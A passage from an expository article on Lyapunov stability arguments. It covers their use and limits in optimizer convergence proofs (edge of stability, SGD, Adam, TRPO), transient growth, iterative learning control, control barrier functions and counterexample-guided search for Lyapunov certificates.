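With η = 0.3, the threshold is 6.67. While x is near zero, y rises slowly, so the valley gets sharper. Once y passes 6.67, each step multiplies x by a number below −1, and x oscillates more and more widely. When x² exceeds 2ε, y starts to fall. Once y drops below 6.67, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle can start again. A quadratic approximation misses this feedback because it treats y as fixed. Damian and colleagues described the mechanism in 2023 and called it *self-stabilization*.

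In this example, only raising y lowers the loss, so the loss stops falling at the edge. Berthier also gives an example with three weights, in which the stable region is a disc of radius 3.67. The weights reach the edge of the disc and then slide along it to places where the loss is lower.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) introduced a model of the weights' average path, called the *central flow*. The flow continuously follows the downhill direction while staying within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The loss at the averaged weights therefore never rises along the flow and can serve as the Lyapunov function V. The loss at the actual weights is higher by about σ²/η, where σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation, so it can rise when the oscillation grows, even while the loss at the averaged weights falls.

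This makes V usable again, but for a model of training rather than for training itself. Berthier calls the original derivation heuristic and his own "formal rather than rigorous". He has to assume that the average path stays inside the stable region, and he notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples where it doesn't. The researchers who proposed the central flow could compute it only for small networks and found it less accurate at large step sizes.

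Experimental support has grown since then. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a related model that matches gradient descent on an image network and also reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness, which the central flow smooths out. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extended the central flow to Adam, a popular training method discussed below. They derived it from a function of two successive weight settings that *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) introduced. This function is stationary exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two, as it does for 5w² at step size 0.2.

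*Product-Stability* (2026) proves that gradient descent can converge from a region above the threshold, but only for losses that depend on the product of two parameters and meet a further condition. It is less clear why the sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues did not know, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the self-stabilization analysis also assumed the rise without giving a mechanism.

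### Noisy gradients

Most training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. For the loss 5w², let the estimate be 10w + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². With V = w², the expected value after one step is

E[V(t+1)] = (1 − 10η)²·V(t) + η²σ².

At step size 0.15, the expected value of V after one step is 0.25·V + 0.0225σ². On average, V falls if it is above 0.03σ² and rises if it is below, but a single step can increase V whatever its current value.

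The learner therefore comes close to the target and then keeps moving around it. For normally distributed noise, *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives the exact long-run variance of the weight as ησ²/(d(2 − ηd)), where d is the curvature and η is the step size. In this example, the variance is 0.03σ², so the typical distance from the target is 0.17σ. More generally, the distance is proportional to the square root of the step size when the step size is small (*Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2026), so halving the distance requires quartering the step size.

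To make the learner converge, the step sizes must shrink. The standard tool for proving this is a theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. It concerns a nonnegative random quantity V that satisfies

E[V(n+1)] ≤ (1 + a(n))·V(n) + b(n) − c(n),

where the expectation takes everything up to step n as known, and a, b and c are nonnegative. If the a(n) and the b(n) each have a finite sum, then with probability one V(n) converges to a limit and the c(n) also have a finite sum.

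For the loss 5w² with step sizes η(n), expanding the square gives a = 100η², b = η²σ² and c = 20ηV.

1. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so do a and b, and V converges to some limit.
2. The theorem also implies that the sum of 20η(n)·V(n) is finite.
3. If the step sizes themselves add up to infinity, V can't stay above any positive number, because the sum in the second step would then be infinite. The limit must be zero.

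The step sizes η(n) = 0.1/n meet both conditions. With these, w after n steps is −0.1 times the average of the n noise terms, so its typical size is 0.1σ/√n, or 0.01σ after 100 steps.

Step sizes can also shrink too fast. With η(n) = 0.1/(n+1)² and no noise, the steps multiply w by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product of these factors is ½. Starting from w = 1, w converges to 0.5, although the loss falls at every step.

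A constant step size doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because b is then the same positive number at every step. Convergence is still possible if the noise vanishes at the target, which happens when a model can fit every training example perfectly. Suppose there are two examples, with losses 2w² and 8w², and each step picks one at random. Both losses, and their average 5w², are minimized at w = 0. At step size 0.05, each step multiplies w by 0.8 or 0.2, so w converges to zero.

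At step size 0.15, still below 2/L, the factors are 0.4 and −1.4. The average of their squares is 1.06, so the expected value of V grows by 6 per cent per step. Yet almost every run converges, because two steps, one with each factor, multiply the distance by 0.56. The average grows because of rare runs that draw −1.4 unusually often. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) makes the related point that, for noisy gradients, a step size below 2/L is necessary but not sufficient to avoid a blow-up in the variance.

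The classical Robbins-Siegmund theorem requires the additive term b to be summable. For some reinforcement-learning algorithms, only the squares of b are summable, even when the step sizes shrink properly. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to this case.

### Moving targets

All these results assume that the target stays where it is. For a content filter, the right threshold may move as users change what they write. Suppose the filter halves its error at each step, as before, but the right threshold then moves down by 0.02. The error follows

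x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + 0.02.

The filter's error falls from 0.4 to 0.22, 0.13 and 0.085, and settles at 0.04, where each step removes 0.02 and the shift adds 0.02. If the filter starts exactly on target, V, the squared error, rises from 0 to 0.0016.

If, at each step, the filter closes a fraction s of the gap (with s at most 1) and the target moves by no more than d, the error ends up within d/s of zero. This property is called ultimate boundedness, and the size of the bound depends on d, which comes from the environment.

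A faster filter follows the target more closely, but it also reacts more to noise. Suppose its measurement of the right threshold has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter's typical error is 0.20 if it closes a tenth of the gap per step, nearly all from lag, and 0.10 if it closes the whole gap, nearly all from noise. Closing half the gap per step gives a typical error of 0.07.

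### A stability theorem for a drifting classifier

*Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (Pan, Zhu et al., 2025, presented at NeurIPS) applies this kind of argument to a classifier that detects misinformation from text and images. The system, LS-OGD, keeps training while in use. A controller tracks the classifier's accuracy and adjusts the learning rate η and a fusion weight, which determines how much the text counts relative to the image.

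They assume that drift in the data disturbs the error e by an amount δ of at most δ_max per step. They also assume that the model is capable of learning each new situation and that small changes have proportionately small effects. With V = e²/2, their main theorem states that the error eventually stays within some fixed bound, and that it converges to zero if the drift stops. They illustrate it with the rule

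e(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)·e(t) + δ(t),

where λ measures how effective learning is. The bound is then about δ_max/(ηλ). With ηλ = 0.5 and δ_max = 0.02 it is 0.04, as for the filter.

The general proof has a gap. Expanding V produces the term e·δ, but the lemma that Pan and colleagues derive from it contains η·|e|·|δ|, which is at least 100 times smaller for the learning rates in their experiments. Their scalar rule provides a counterexample. When e = 1, η = 0.01, λ = 1 and δ = 0.02, the next error is 1.01, so V rises by about 0.01, but the lemma, with the constants from the proof, implies that V falls by at least 0.0097.

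Restoring the missing factor and keeping the learning rate above a fixed minimum repairs the bounded-error part but makes the bound much larger. In the counterexample, the error settles at 2, while the lemma implies about 0.02. In the experiments, the error is one minus the accuracy, so it can't exceed 1 and a bound of 2 would provide no information.

The claim that the error converges to zero relies on another strong step. Pan and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights achieves the minimum error, which need not be zero. From this, they conclude that learning always pushes the error towards zero, which can't be true if the best possible classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

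In the experiments, the classifier trained for 1,000 steps on material from up to 2014, then ran for 3,000 steps on later, altered material. The images were compressed, blurred and given added noise, and the texts had keywords replaced and a fixed phrase appended. LS-OGD was compared with a copy of the classifier whose weights stayed frozen after the first phase. The frozen copy's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to zero. LS-OGD scored much better, but its score fluctuated.

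The comparison shows that continued training helped, but not that the controller did, because it lacks a classifier that kept training with fixed settings. The controller also used information about which kind of data the experimenters had altered. It needed the correct labels during operation, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The implemented rule for the learning rate also differs from the stated rationale, which is that the controller should learn faster when errors rise. The controller raises the learning rate only if accuracy drops by more than 70 per cent of its earlier value, for example from 0.9 to below 0.27. If the drop is between 20 and 70 per cent, the controller lowers the learning rate, which in the scalar rule makes the bound larger.

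Pan and colleagues take the bounded error in their plots as support for the theorem, but the frozen copy's error also stayed bounded. Testing the theorem would require an independent estimate of δ_max and a predicted bound well below 1.

### The error in Adam's convergence proof

Adam, an optimizer Kingma and Ba published in 2015, became one of the most widely used training methods. It keeps running averages of recent gradients (m) and their squares (v), and moves each weight by −α·m/√v, where α is the step size. The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Kingma and Ba included a convergence proof for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum.

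In 2018 Reddi and colleagues showed that the proof was wrong and that its conclusion could also fail. Their simplest example has a single weight x between −1 and 1 and a loss that repeats every three steps, such as 3x at the first step and −x at the next two. The losses over each cycle add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1.

Let β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once the running average v has settled into its cycle, the moves, in multiples of the step size, are as follows. The last column shows the moves for AMSGrad, the replacement that Reddi and colleagues proposed.

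| Step in cycle | Gradient | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Adam moves towards +1, the worst point. The large gradient is the informative one, but it raises v, the running average of squared gradients, at the same step, which shrinks the resulting update. Its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive, so they are scaled down less.

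The original proof uses a squared distance to the best point, weighted by √v/α. The changes in this weight add up to a manageable total if the weight never falls, but in the example √v drops from 2.86 to 1.31 in a single step. AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest v so far, which can't fall. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) describes this difference as a central reason for Adam's failure to converge.

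A β₂ of 0.1 is far from 0.999, a common value in practice. At 0.999, v barely changes within a cycle, and Adam moves the right way in this example. But Reddi and colleagues also proved a general version in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (posted in 2019). For any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem with random gradients on which Adam doesn't converge to the best point. Because the problem is constructed after the settings are fixed, the result doesn't rule out that suitable settings work for a given problem.

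In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that AMSGrad's proof, like the original Adam proof, wrongly treated settings that vary over time as equal. They gave a counterexample, a new proof for AMSGrad and a variant called AdamX. These guarantees don't extend to every non-convex loss. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex case in which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum.

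Adam's original convergence theorem is false as a general statement, and AMSGrad has a corrected proof for convex problems. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) gives a new example in which Adam fails with fixed settings and bounded gradients, and notes that practitioners still seem to use Adam more than AMSGrad. Adam is popular because it performs well in practice, and the counterexamples didn't change that.

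### TRPO's monotonic-improvement theorem

The theorem behind *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO) is correct, but it covers a different algorithm from the one people run. TRPO is a method for reinforcement learning, in which a system uses rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the expected total reward under the policy, with later rewards counting less. If the return never falls, its negative never rises and can serve as the Lyapunov function V.

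Measuring the return of a new policy requires running it. One can estimate it beforehand from data collected with the old policy, but the estimate becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge. Schulman and colleagues proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) that

return(new) ≥ estimate(new) − C·D(old, new),

where D is the largest divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The right-hand side is a guaranteed minimum for the new policy's return. For the old policy itself, the divergence is zero and the minimum equals the true return. Choosing the policy with the highest guaranteed minimum therefore never lowers the return.

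The difficulty is that C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)² can be very large. γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and ε is the largest difference a single action can make to the expected return. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600ε, so the penalty outweighs the gain from all but tiny policy changes.

Schulman and colleagues presented TRPO as an approximation to the algorithm in the theorem. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the divergence, which allows larger updates. It also limits the average divergence over the states visited, not the largest, and estimates both the objective and the divergence from samples. The theorem covers none of these changes. In experiments published in 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that the estimated objective often failed to match the true return and that the estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true ones.

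Later theory closed part of the gap. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) replaced the largest divergence in the bound with the average one, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a bound of this kind to limit how much the return can fall in one TRPO update. The limit is √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy over the old in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is about 1,400ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so when ε = 0.1 the limit is 140, more than the whole return. The same paper reports that TRPO's updates usually improve the return in practice, but this is an experimental observation and doesn't follow from the theorem.

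The theory is stronger for exact calculations. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) finds that the deterministic version of a related method tends to improve monotonically and converges under moderate assumptions.

The original bound is still a common starting point for training language models. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on it for reinforcement learning with language models, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) builds on it for LLM agents. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the estimated gain exceeds the penalty for divergence, and practitioners have to estimate both from a finite sample.

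## Why a falling Lyapunov function does not mean falling danger

A system can become less safe even while V falls at every moment, because V measures progress towards the equilibrium, while a safety limit usually applies to some other quantity along the way. This can happen even for a linear system with two variables, an exact model and a correct proof.

### A limit broken while V falls

Let x1 be the excess pressure in a vessel and x2 the error in a valve's position, with

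x1' = −x1 + 10·x2 and x2' = −2·x2.

The excess pressure and the valve error would each decay if left alone, but while the valve error is positive, it pushes the pressure up. Suppose the vessel can withstand an excess pressure of at most 2.

A suitable V comes from the matrix equation for linear systems, which in continuous time is AᵀP + PA = −Q. If Q is the identity matrix, the solution gives

V = 0.5·x1² + 3.33·x1·x2 + 8.58·x2².

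V then changes at the rate −(x1² + x2²), so it falls everywhere except at the equilibrium (0, 0). V is also positive everywhere else and grows without limit far from the equilibrium. The system therefore converges exponentially to the equilibrium from every starting state.

The solution starting from (0, 1) is x2 = e^(−2t) and x1 = 10·(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). The last column of the table shows the highest future pressure consistent with the current value of V.

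| Time | Pressure x1 | Valve error x2 | V | Highest x1 that V permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8.58 | 6.98 |
| 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 7.84 | 6.67 |
| 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| 1.29 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 2.56 | 3.81 |
| 2.04 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 2.00 |

The pressure is above its limit from time 0.32 to time 1.29. By the time the pressure reaches its peak of 2.5, V has fallen by a third.

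V falls at the rate x1² + x2² and ends at zero, so its value at any moment is the squared distance from the equilibrium integrated over all future time, as in Massera's construction. This integral shrinks as time passes because less of the excursion lies ahead, so V can fall even while the pressure is rising. Every stable linear system has a V of this kind, however far its state travels before it settles.

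The excursion is an example of *transient growth*. The system has two eigenvectors, which are patterns that shrink without changing shape. (1, 0) decays at rate 1 and (−10, 1) at rate 2. The starting state (0, 1) equals 10 × (1, 0) + (−10, 1), so its pressure is the sum of +10 and −10, which cancel. By time 0.69 these have shrunk to +5 and −2.5, leaving a pressure of 2.5. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) uses the same curve, e^(−t) − e^(−2t), to explain sudden deviations in systems that are stable throughout.

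This kind of cancellation requires eigenvectors that are not perpendicular. Matrices with perpendicular eigenvectors are called *normal*, and systems governed by them can't show transient growth. According to *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023), stable non-normal systems may amplify a disturbance by several orders of magnitude before it decays.

A common stability test misses this growth because it checks only whether the eigenvalues are negative. The eigenvalues here are −1 and −2 however strong the coupling is, but the peak pressure is a quarter of the coupling coefficient. With a coefficient of 10,000 instead of 10, the pressure would peak at 2,500. *Efficient Computation of Power System Maximum Transient Linear Growth* (2023) raises the same problem for electricity grids.

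The *numerical abscissa*, the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, is a better test for early growth. It is 3.5 for the vessel, and a positive value means that some states move away from the equilibrium at first, as *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) explains.

### The overshoot that V permits

V does limit the excursion. The matrix P behind it has eigenvalues 0.17 and 8.91, so V always lies between 0.17 and 8.91 times the squared distance |x|² from the equilibrium. Since V never rises,

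0.17·|x(t)|² ≤ V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ 8.91·|x(0)|².

The condition number of P, which is the ratio of its two eigenvalues, is about 52.5. Its square root is about 7.2, so the state's distance from the equilibrium can never exceed about seven times its starting distance.

A similar calculation shows that the highest pressure among all states with a given V is 2.38·√V, listed in the last column of the table. As V falls, this upper bound falls too, but the pressure can still rise as long as it stays within the bound. The bound does not reach 2 until time 2.04, well after the pressure has risen above 2 and fallen back.

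The sevenfold bound is loose, because no starting state leads to growth by more than a factor of 2.6. A different V can give a tighter bound. For example, V = x1² + 12.5·x2² changes at the rate −2·(x1 − 5·x2)², which is never positive, and it limits growth to a factor of 3.5. *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints* (2020) describes how to search for the P with the smallest condition number, and notes that even the bound from that P may exceed the true maximum. For the vessel, the best quadratic V still allows a pressure of 3.4 from the start (0, 1). A vessel that could withstand a pressure of 3 would be safe when started there, but no quadratic V that never rises could prove it.

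Many theorems in adaptive control state only that every signal stays bounded, without giving a value for the bound. Anderson has remarked that such a theorem allows absurdly large currents in a small motor. The scalar controller in the worked example does have an explicit bound, but calculating it requires an upper limit on the unknown parameter error.

### Iterative learning control

The most extreme known examples come from *iterative learning control*, which improves a machine's performance at a task it repeats. A robot makes the same movement each time from the same starting position, and the algorithm uses the error recorded in one repetition to change the commands for the next.

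In the simplest version, the command at each moment changes by a gain φ times the error that followed it. If φ is 1 and a robot arm was 2 degrees too low, the next command for that moment is 2 degrees higher. Longman (2003), in *On the Interaction Between Theory, Experiments, and Simulation*, says his group came to regard this rule as nearly universal. For a linear system, the error provably converges to zero if φ has the right sign and is small enough, and if a command has some effect on the output one time step later. The rest of the system's dynamics don't matter. For the group's robot, φ could be as large as 90.

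When the group applied the rule to a robot with seven joints, the error fell about fiftyfold in nine repetitions, then began to grow. By the fifteenth repetition the robot was so noisy that they stopped for fear of damaging it.

They turned to a simulation of one joint, in which the numbers became too large for the computer. They then shortened the movement from six seconds to one, reduced the sampling rate and simplified the path slightly. This time the computer could follow the whole process:

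| Repetition | Typical (root-mean-square) error, in radians |
|---|---|
| start | 0.4330 |
| 7 | 0.1402 |
| 62,132 | 1.1991 × 10⁵¹ |
| 300,000 | 1.3145 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The theorem was right, since the error did converge to zero. But Longman points out that a real robot would wear out long before 300,000 repetitions, and that turning a joint by 10⁵¹ radians would break its wires. He concludes that convergence is a small achievement in this field compared with good behaviour during learning.

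The simulated error follows a stable linear rule from one repetition to the next, so it has a quadratic V that falls at every repetition. Yet between the seventh repetition and the 62,132nd, the error itself grew by a factor of 2.8 × 10⁵¹. V can fall throughout that growth only if the square root of V's condition number is at least that large.

A smaller example shows where such growth comes from. *A Learning-Based Method for High-Performance Tracking Control* (Bristow, Tharayil and Alleyne, 2006) considers a movement of 50 time steps and a gain of 0.5. A command of size 1 changes the output by 1 at the next step, but by 3.9 eight or nine steps after that. So a correction that removes half of an error now creates an error later in the movement that is almost four times as large as the correction.

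The error at the first time step halves with each repetition because no earlier correction disturbs it. Once that error has nearly vanished, the error at the second step can settle, and then the third, until the whole movement is accurate. All 50 eigenvalues are 0.5, well inside the stable range, but the total error still grows by nine orders of magnitude over the first 12 repetitions.

Bristow and colleagues add that such growth is hard to distinguish from instability in practice. An unstable algorithm can also look stable. On a belt drive, Longman's group tested an algorithm that was unstable in theory. It performed well for 1,000 repetitions, and the instability became visible only after about 2,650. They continued the test that long only because they expected instability from the theory. *A Method to Speed Up Convergence of Iterative Learning Control* (2023) notes that people may stop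 before a slow instability appears.

However, stopping early can be sensible. The robot's error was fifty times smaller after nine repetitions, and an engineer who froze the commands then would have kept the improvement. The convergence theorem doesn't help with this decision because it covers only what happens in the limit.

### Monotonic convergence as a stricter condition

Researchers in iterative learning control therefore treat *monotonic convergence* as a separate design goal. Let e(j) be the list of errors in repetition j and e(∞) the list they converge to. Bristow and colleagues require that

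‖e(∞) − e(j+1)‖ ≤ γ·‖e(∞) − e(j)‖

for some fixed γ below 1, where ‖·‖ is a chosen measure of size. The remaining error must then shrink with every repetition.

For the simple rule, convergence depends on only one property of the plant, the immediate effect of a command, p, and requires |1 − φp| < 1. Monotonic convergence in the root-mean-square error also depends on every delayed effect. The matrix that turns one repetition's errors into the next repetition's must never increase the root-mean-square error, whatever the errors are. The largest factor by which it can multiply that error is its largest *singular value*, which can be enormous even when all its eigenvalues are 0.5. *Multivariable Iterative Learning Control Design Procedures* (2018), which uses an industrial printer as its example, also separates the two conditions and warns that the first doesn't guarantee good behaviour during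 learning.

For long movements, one can check the condition at each frequency separately. In the example with 50 steps, a constant command eventually produces an output 100 times as large. With a gain of 0.5, a constant error in a very long movement would be multiplied by −49 at each repetition. A gain below 0.02 would prevent this growth, but at frequencies where the output lags the command by more than a quarter of a cycle, the correction arrives so late that it adds to the error for every positive gain. Parks found the same quarter-cycle limit for simple adaptive controllers.

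The usual remedy is a filter that stops the algorithm from learning at frequencies where the error grows. Longman recommends choosing the cut-off by observing in experiments where this growth starts, because models are least reliable at high frequencies, where a single neglected piece of dynamics can add a lag of 90 degrees. *Learning for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) reports a case in which the error fell for the first three tasks and then grew without bound, and uses such a filter to obtain monotonic convergence. However, Bristow and colleagues state that the error converges to zero for every desired movement only without a filter, so designers who want reliably good transients have to accept some permanent error.

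Even monotonic convergence does not guarantee safety. *Overcoming Output Constraints in Iterative Learning Control Systems by Reference Adaptation* (2020) observes that it restricts the possible errors, which could otherwise become arbitrarily large, but is not enough for a machine with hard limits on its output. Suppose the errors at two moments are both 1 in one repetition, then 1.3 and 0 in the next. The root-mean-square error has fallen from 1 to 0.92, but the largest error has risen by 30 per cent, so the machine would now hit a wall 1.2 units from its intended path.

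### Stability and safety

Stability concerns where a system ends up, while safety concerns which states it must never enter. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction to computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety for programs in 1977. A safety property requires that bad things don't happen, and a *liveness* property requires that good things eventually do. On this view, asymptotic stability is a liveness property. Ames and colleagues argue that control theory has paid much more attention to liveness than to safety.

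An equilibrium can be stable and harmful. If a train's equilibrium is at rest on a level crossing, a controller that returns it there after every small push keeps it in danger. A system can also be safe without settling. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 keeps the room in a comfortable range, but the temperature never becomes constant, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it converges.

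Mathematically, safety means *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant if every path that starts in it never leaves. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses the same idea to define safety for learning systems, which must never enter a given set of unsafe states.

A sublevel set of V is forward invariant if V doesn't rise anywhere in it. If the set also lies within the safety limits, V proves safety for every start inside it. For the vessel, the largest such set is V ≤ 0.71, which includes starts at zero pressure with a valve error of up to 0.29. Using V = x1² + 12.5·x2² instead raises that valve error to 0.57. Both proofs cover only some of the safe starts, because the vessel stays within its limit for initial valve errors of up to 0.8.

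Ames and colleagues consider this use of V overly restrictive, because it makes every smaller sublevel set invariant too. Safety requires only that the system stay inside the outermost boundary. A room with a thermostat can safely warm and cool between its limits, but if V had to keep falling, the room could never return to a temperature farther from the target.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h describes the safe set directly. It is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that the set is forward invariant exactly when h doesn't decrease at any point of the boundary, provided h is smooth and has a nonzero gradient there. This is hard to use as a design rule because it doesn't constrain the controller until the system reaches the boundary. Requiring h never to decrease would be too strict, because a robot could then never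 move closer to a wall.

The modern condition lies between these extremes. At every state, the controller must choose an input for which

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose a robot should stay at least one metre from a wall, and let h be its distance from the wall minus one metre. If α(h) = 0.5·h, the robot may approach at no more than half of h per second. With 10 metres to spare it may move at 5 metres per second, and with 1 metre to spare at 0.5. The inequality implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−0.5t), so h can approach zero but never becomes negative.

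If something pushes the robot past the line, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the controller has to increase h again. Ames and colleagues emphasize this property because noise and modelling errors can carry a real system out of its safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under a lasting disturbance, the guarantee applies to a larger set. If the robot moves up to 0.2 metres per second faster towards the wall than commanded, it can end up to 0.4 metres past the line. Engineers can allow for this by moving the line, if they know how large the disturbance can get. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies the barrier condition to systems whose state isn't known exactly, which also requires a margin.

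Barrier conditions are harder to guarantee in adaptive systems because the rate h' depends on plant parameters that the controller has yet to learn. In the Lyapunov proof, the update rule cancels the unknown term, whatever its size, but a barrier condition has to hold from the start, when the estimates may be at their worst. For the plant x' = c·x + u, keeping x from exceeding 1.2 requires u ≤ −1.2·c whenever x reaches 1.2. A controller can ensure this only if it is given an upper limit for c or for the initial error in its estimate of c. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) develops barrier functions for uncertain models of this kind.

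### Controllers that combine both conditions

Since a system should usually reach its goal and stay safe on the way, engineers often impose both conditions at once. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimization problem, a *quadratic program*. It chooses the input u and a number w that minimize

|u|² + p·w²

subject to V' ≤ −γ(V) + w and h' ≥ −α(h), where γ is a function like α and p is a positive weight.

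The two conditions can conflict, for instance when an obstacle lies between a robot and its goal. The variable w lets V fall more slowly than intended, or even rise, and p sets the penalty for this. The barrier condition can't be relaxed in the same way, so safety takes priority over progress.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found that this controller can get stuck forever. In their example, a robot moves in a plane and can choose its velocity freely. Its goal is (0, 0), the Lyapunov function is V = 3·x1² + 0.5·x2², and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3).

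A robot at (0, 4.5) is at the top of the obstacle, where V is 10.125. The obstacle blocks the direct way down. If the robot moves 0.1 to the side along the edge, V rises to 10.140, because V gives sideways distance six times the weight of vertical distance. Every permitted small move raises V, so the program sets the velocity to zero and uses w to make up for the missing progress. The point is an asymptotically stable equilibrium that attracts robots from a region above the obstacle. Even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the goal.

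The trap depends on the choice of V. For this obstacle, it exists when V weights sideways distance more than three times as heavily as vertical distance. With equal weights, the top of the obstacle is still an equilibrium, but any small sideways displacement sends the robot round the obstacle to its goal. A V with unequal weights is a valid Lyapunov function when there is no obstacle, and the obstacle's h is a valid barrier function, so checking each separately doesn't reveal the problem.

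To remove the equilibria on the boundary, Reis and colleagues let the controller rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle. They prove that this works under certain conditions, including a convex barrier function, and with this change every robot in their simulations reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria for a broader class of systems and proposes a different modification of the program.

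A related design, the *safety filter*, starts from a controller that already reaches the goal and changes its control input as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the filtered system can have unwanted equilibria, cycle forever or move off to infinity, although the system does none of these under the original controller. In a plane with a bounded unsafe region, the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, so there is at least one.

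If there is only one such point, it may be harmless, because it is a saddle point: nearly all nearby paths move away from it, as they do from the top of the obstacle when the weights are equal. For the V of Reis and colleagues and a controller that heads straight down its slope, there are three points: the trap at (0, 4.5) and saddle points at (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). Mestres and colleagues also prove that the positions of these points don't depend on the choice of h or α, so a designer can't remove the trap by describing the same obstacle with a different barrier function. Tuning the filter suitably can prevent unbounded paths under mild assumptions, and it can prevent cycles in the plane.

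Kushwaha and Biron still list deadlock as an open problem for learning systems with strict barrier filters. For systems that combine Lyapunov and barrier functions, the open problem they list is whether both conditions can hold at once when the model is uncertain.

### V as a proxy for harm

A falling V implies falling danger if the danger is an increasing function of V. More often, the best one can get is an upper limit on the danger that shrinks with V, like the limit on the vessel's pressure. Both require a known relationship between V and the harm in question. Lyapunov's conditions don't include this relationship, and a designer can meet them without measuring any harm.

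Designers tend to build V from what they can measure. Suppose a content filter is adjusted to reduce V, the number of harmful messages that get through each day, as counted by an automated classifier. Over a month, V falls steadily from 200 to 20. Meanwhile, users learn to rephrase their messages, and the number of harmful messages that get through without the classifier recognizing them rises from 100 a day to 400. The daily total has risen from 300 to 420. The proof that V converges can still be correct, because V doesn't include the unrecognized messages.

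Barrier functions have the same limitation. A drone that hovers at the edge of an obstacle until its battery runs out satisfies its barrier condition up to the moment it falls, because the barrier function h measures the distance to the obstacle, not the remaining charge.

If V leaves out the vessel's pressure, it can fall almost to zero while the pressure keeps rising. Suppose the modeller had included only the valve error x2 in the state. Then V = x2² would satisfy all of Lyapunov's conditions, and the proof of convergence would take one line. The same proof would hold if the pressure reinforced itself instead of decaying, according to x1' = x1 + 10·x2. Starting from (0, 1), V would then fall to 0.000006 by time 3, while the pressure would rise to 67.

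## Computer-checked certificates and what they are proofs about

Every V so far came from a matrix equation or an informed guess, but neither is available for most nonlinear systems. In the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*, applied mathematician Jun Liu calls finding a Lyapunov function "often a notoriously difficult task". His group and several others therefore use a neural network to generate a candidate V and a separate program to check it.

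### Searching for V by counterexample

In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, a learner proposes a function V and a second program searches for a state where V violates Lyapunov's conditions. If it finds one, the learner adjusts V to fix the violation, and the loop repeats until the search finds none.

The pressure vessel from the previous section, for example, has the equations x1' = −x1 + 10·x2 and x2' = −2·x2. If the learner can only try functions of the form V = x1² + c·x2², it has to find c. V then changes at the rate −2·x1² + 20·x1·x2 − 4c·x2², which should be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

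| Proposed c | Counterexample (x1, x2) | Rate of change of V there | c that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | +14 | above 4.5 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | +12 | above 8 |
| 9 | (4, 1) | +12 | above 12 |
| 13 | none exists | | |

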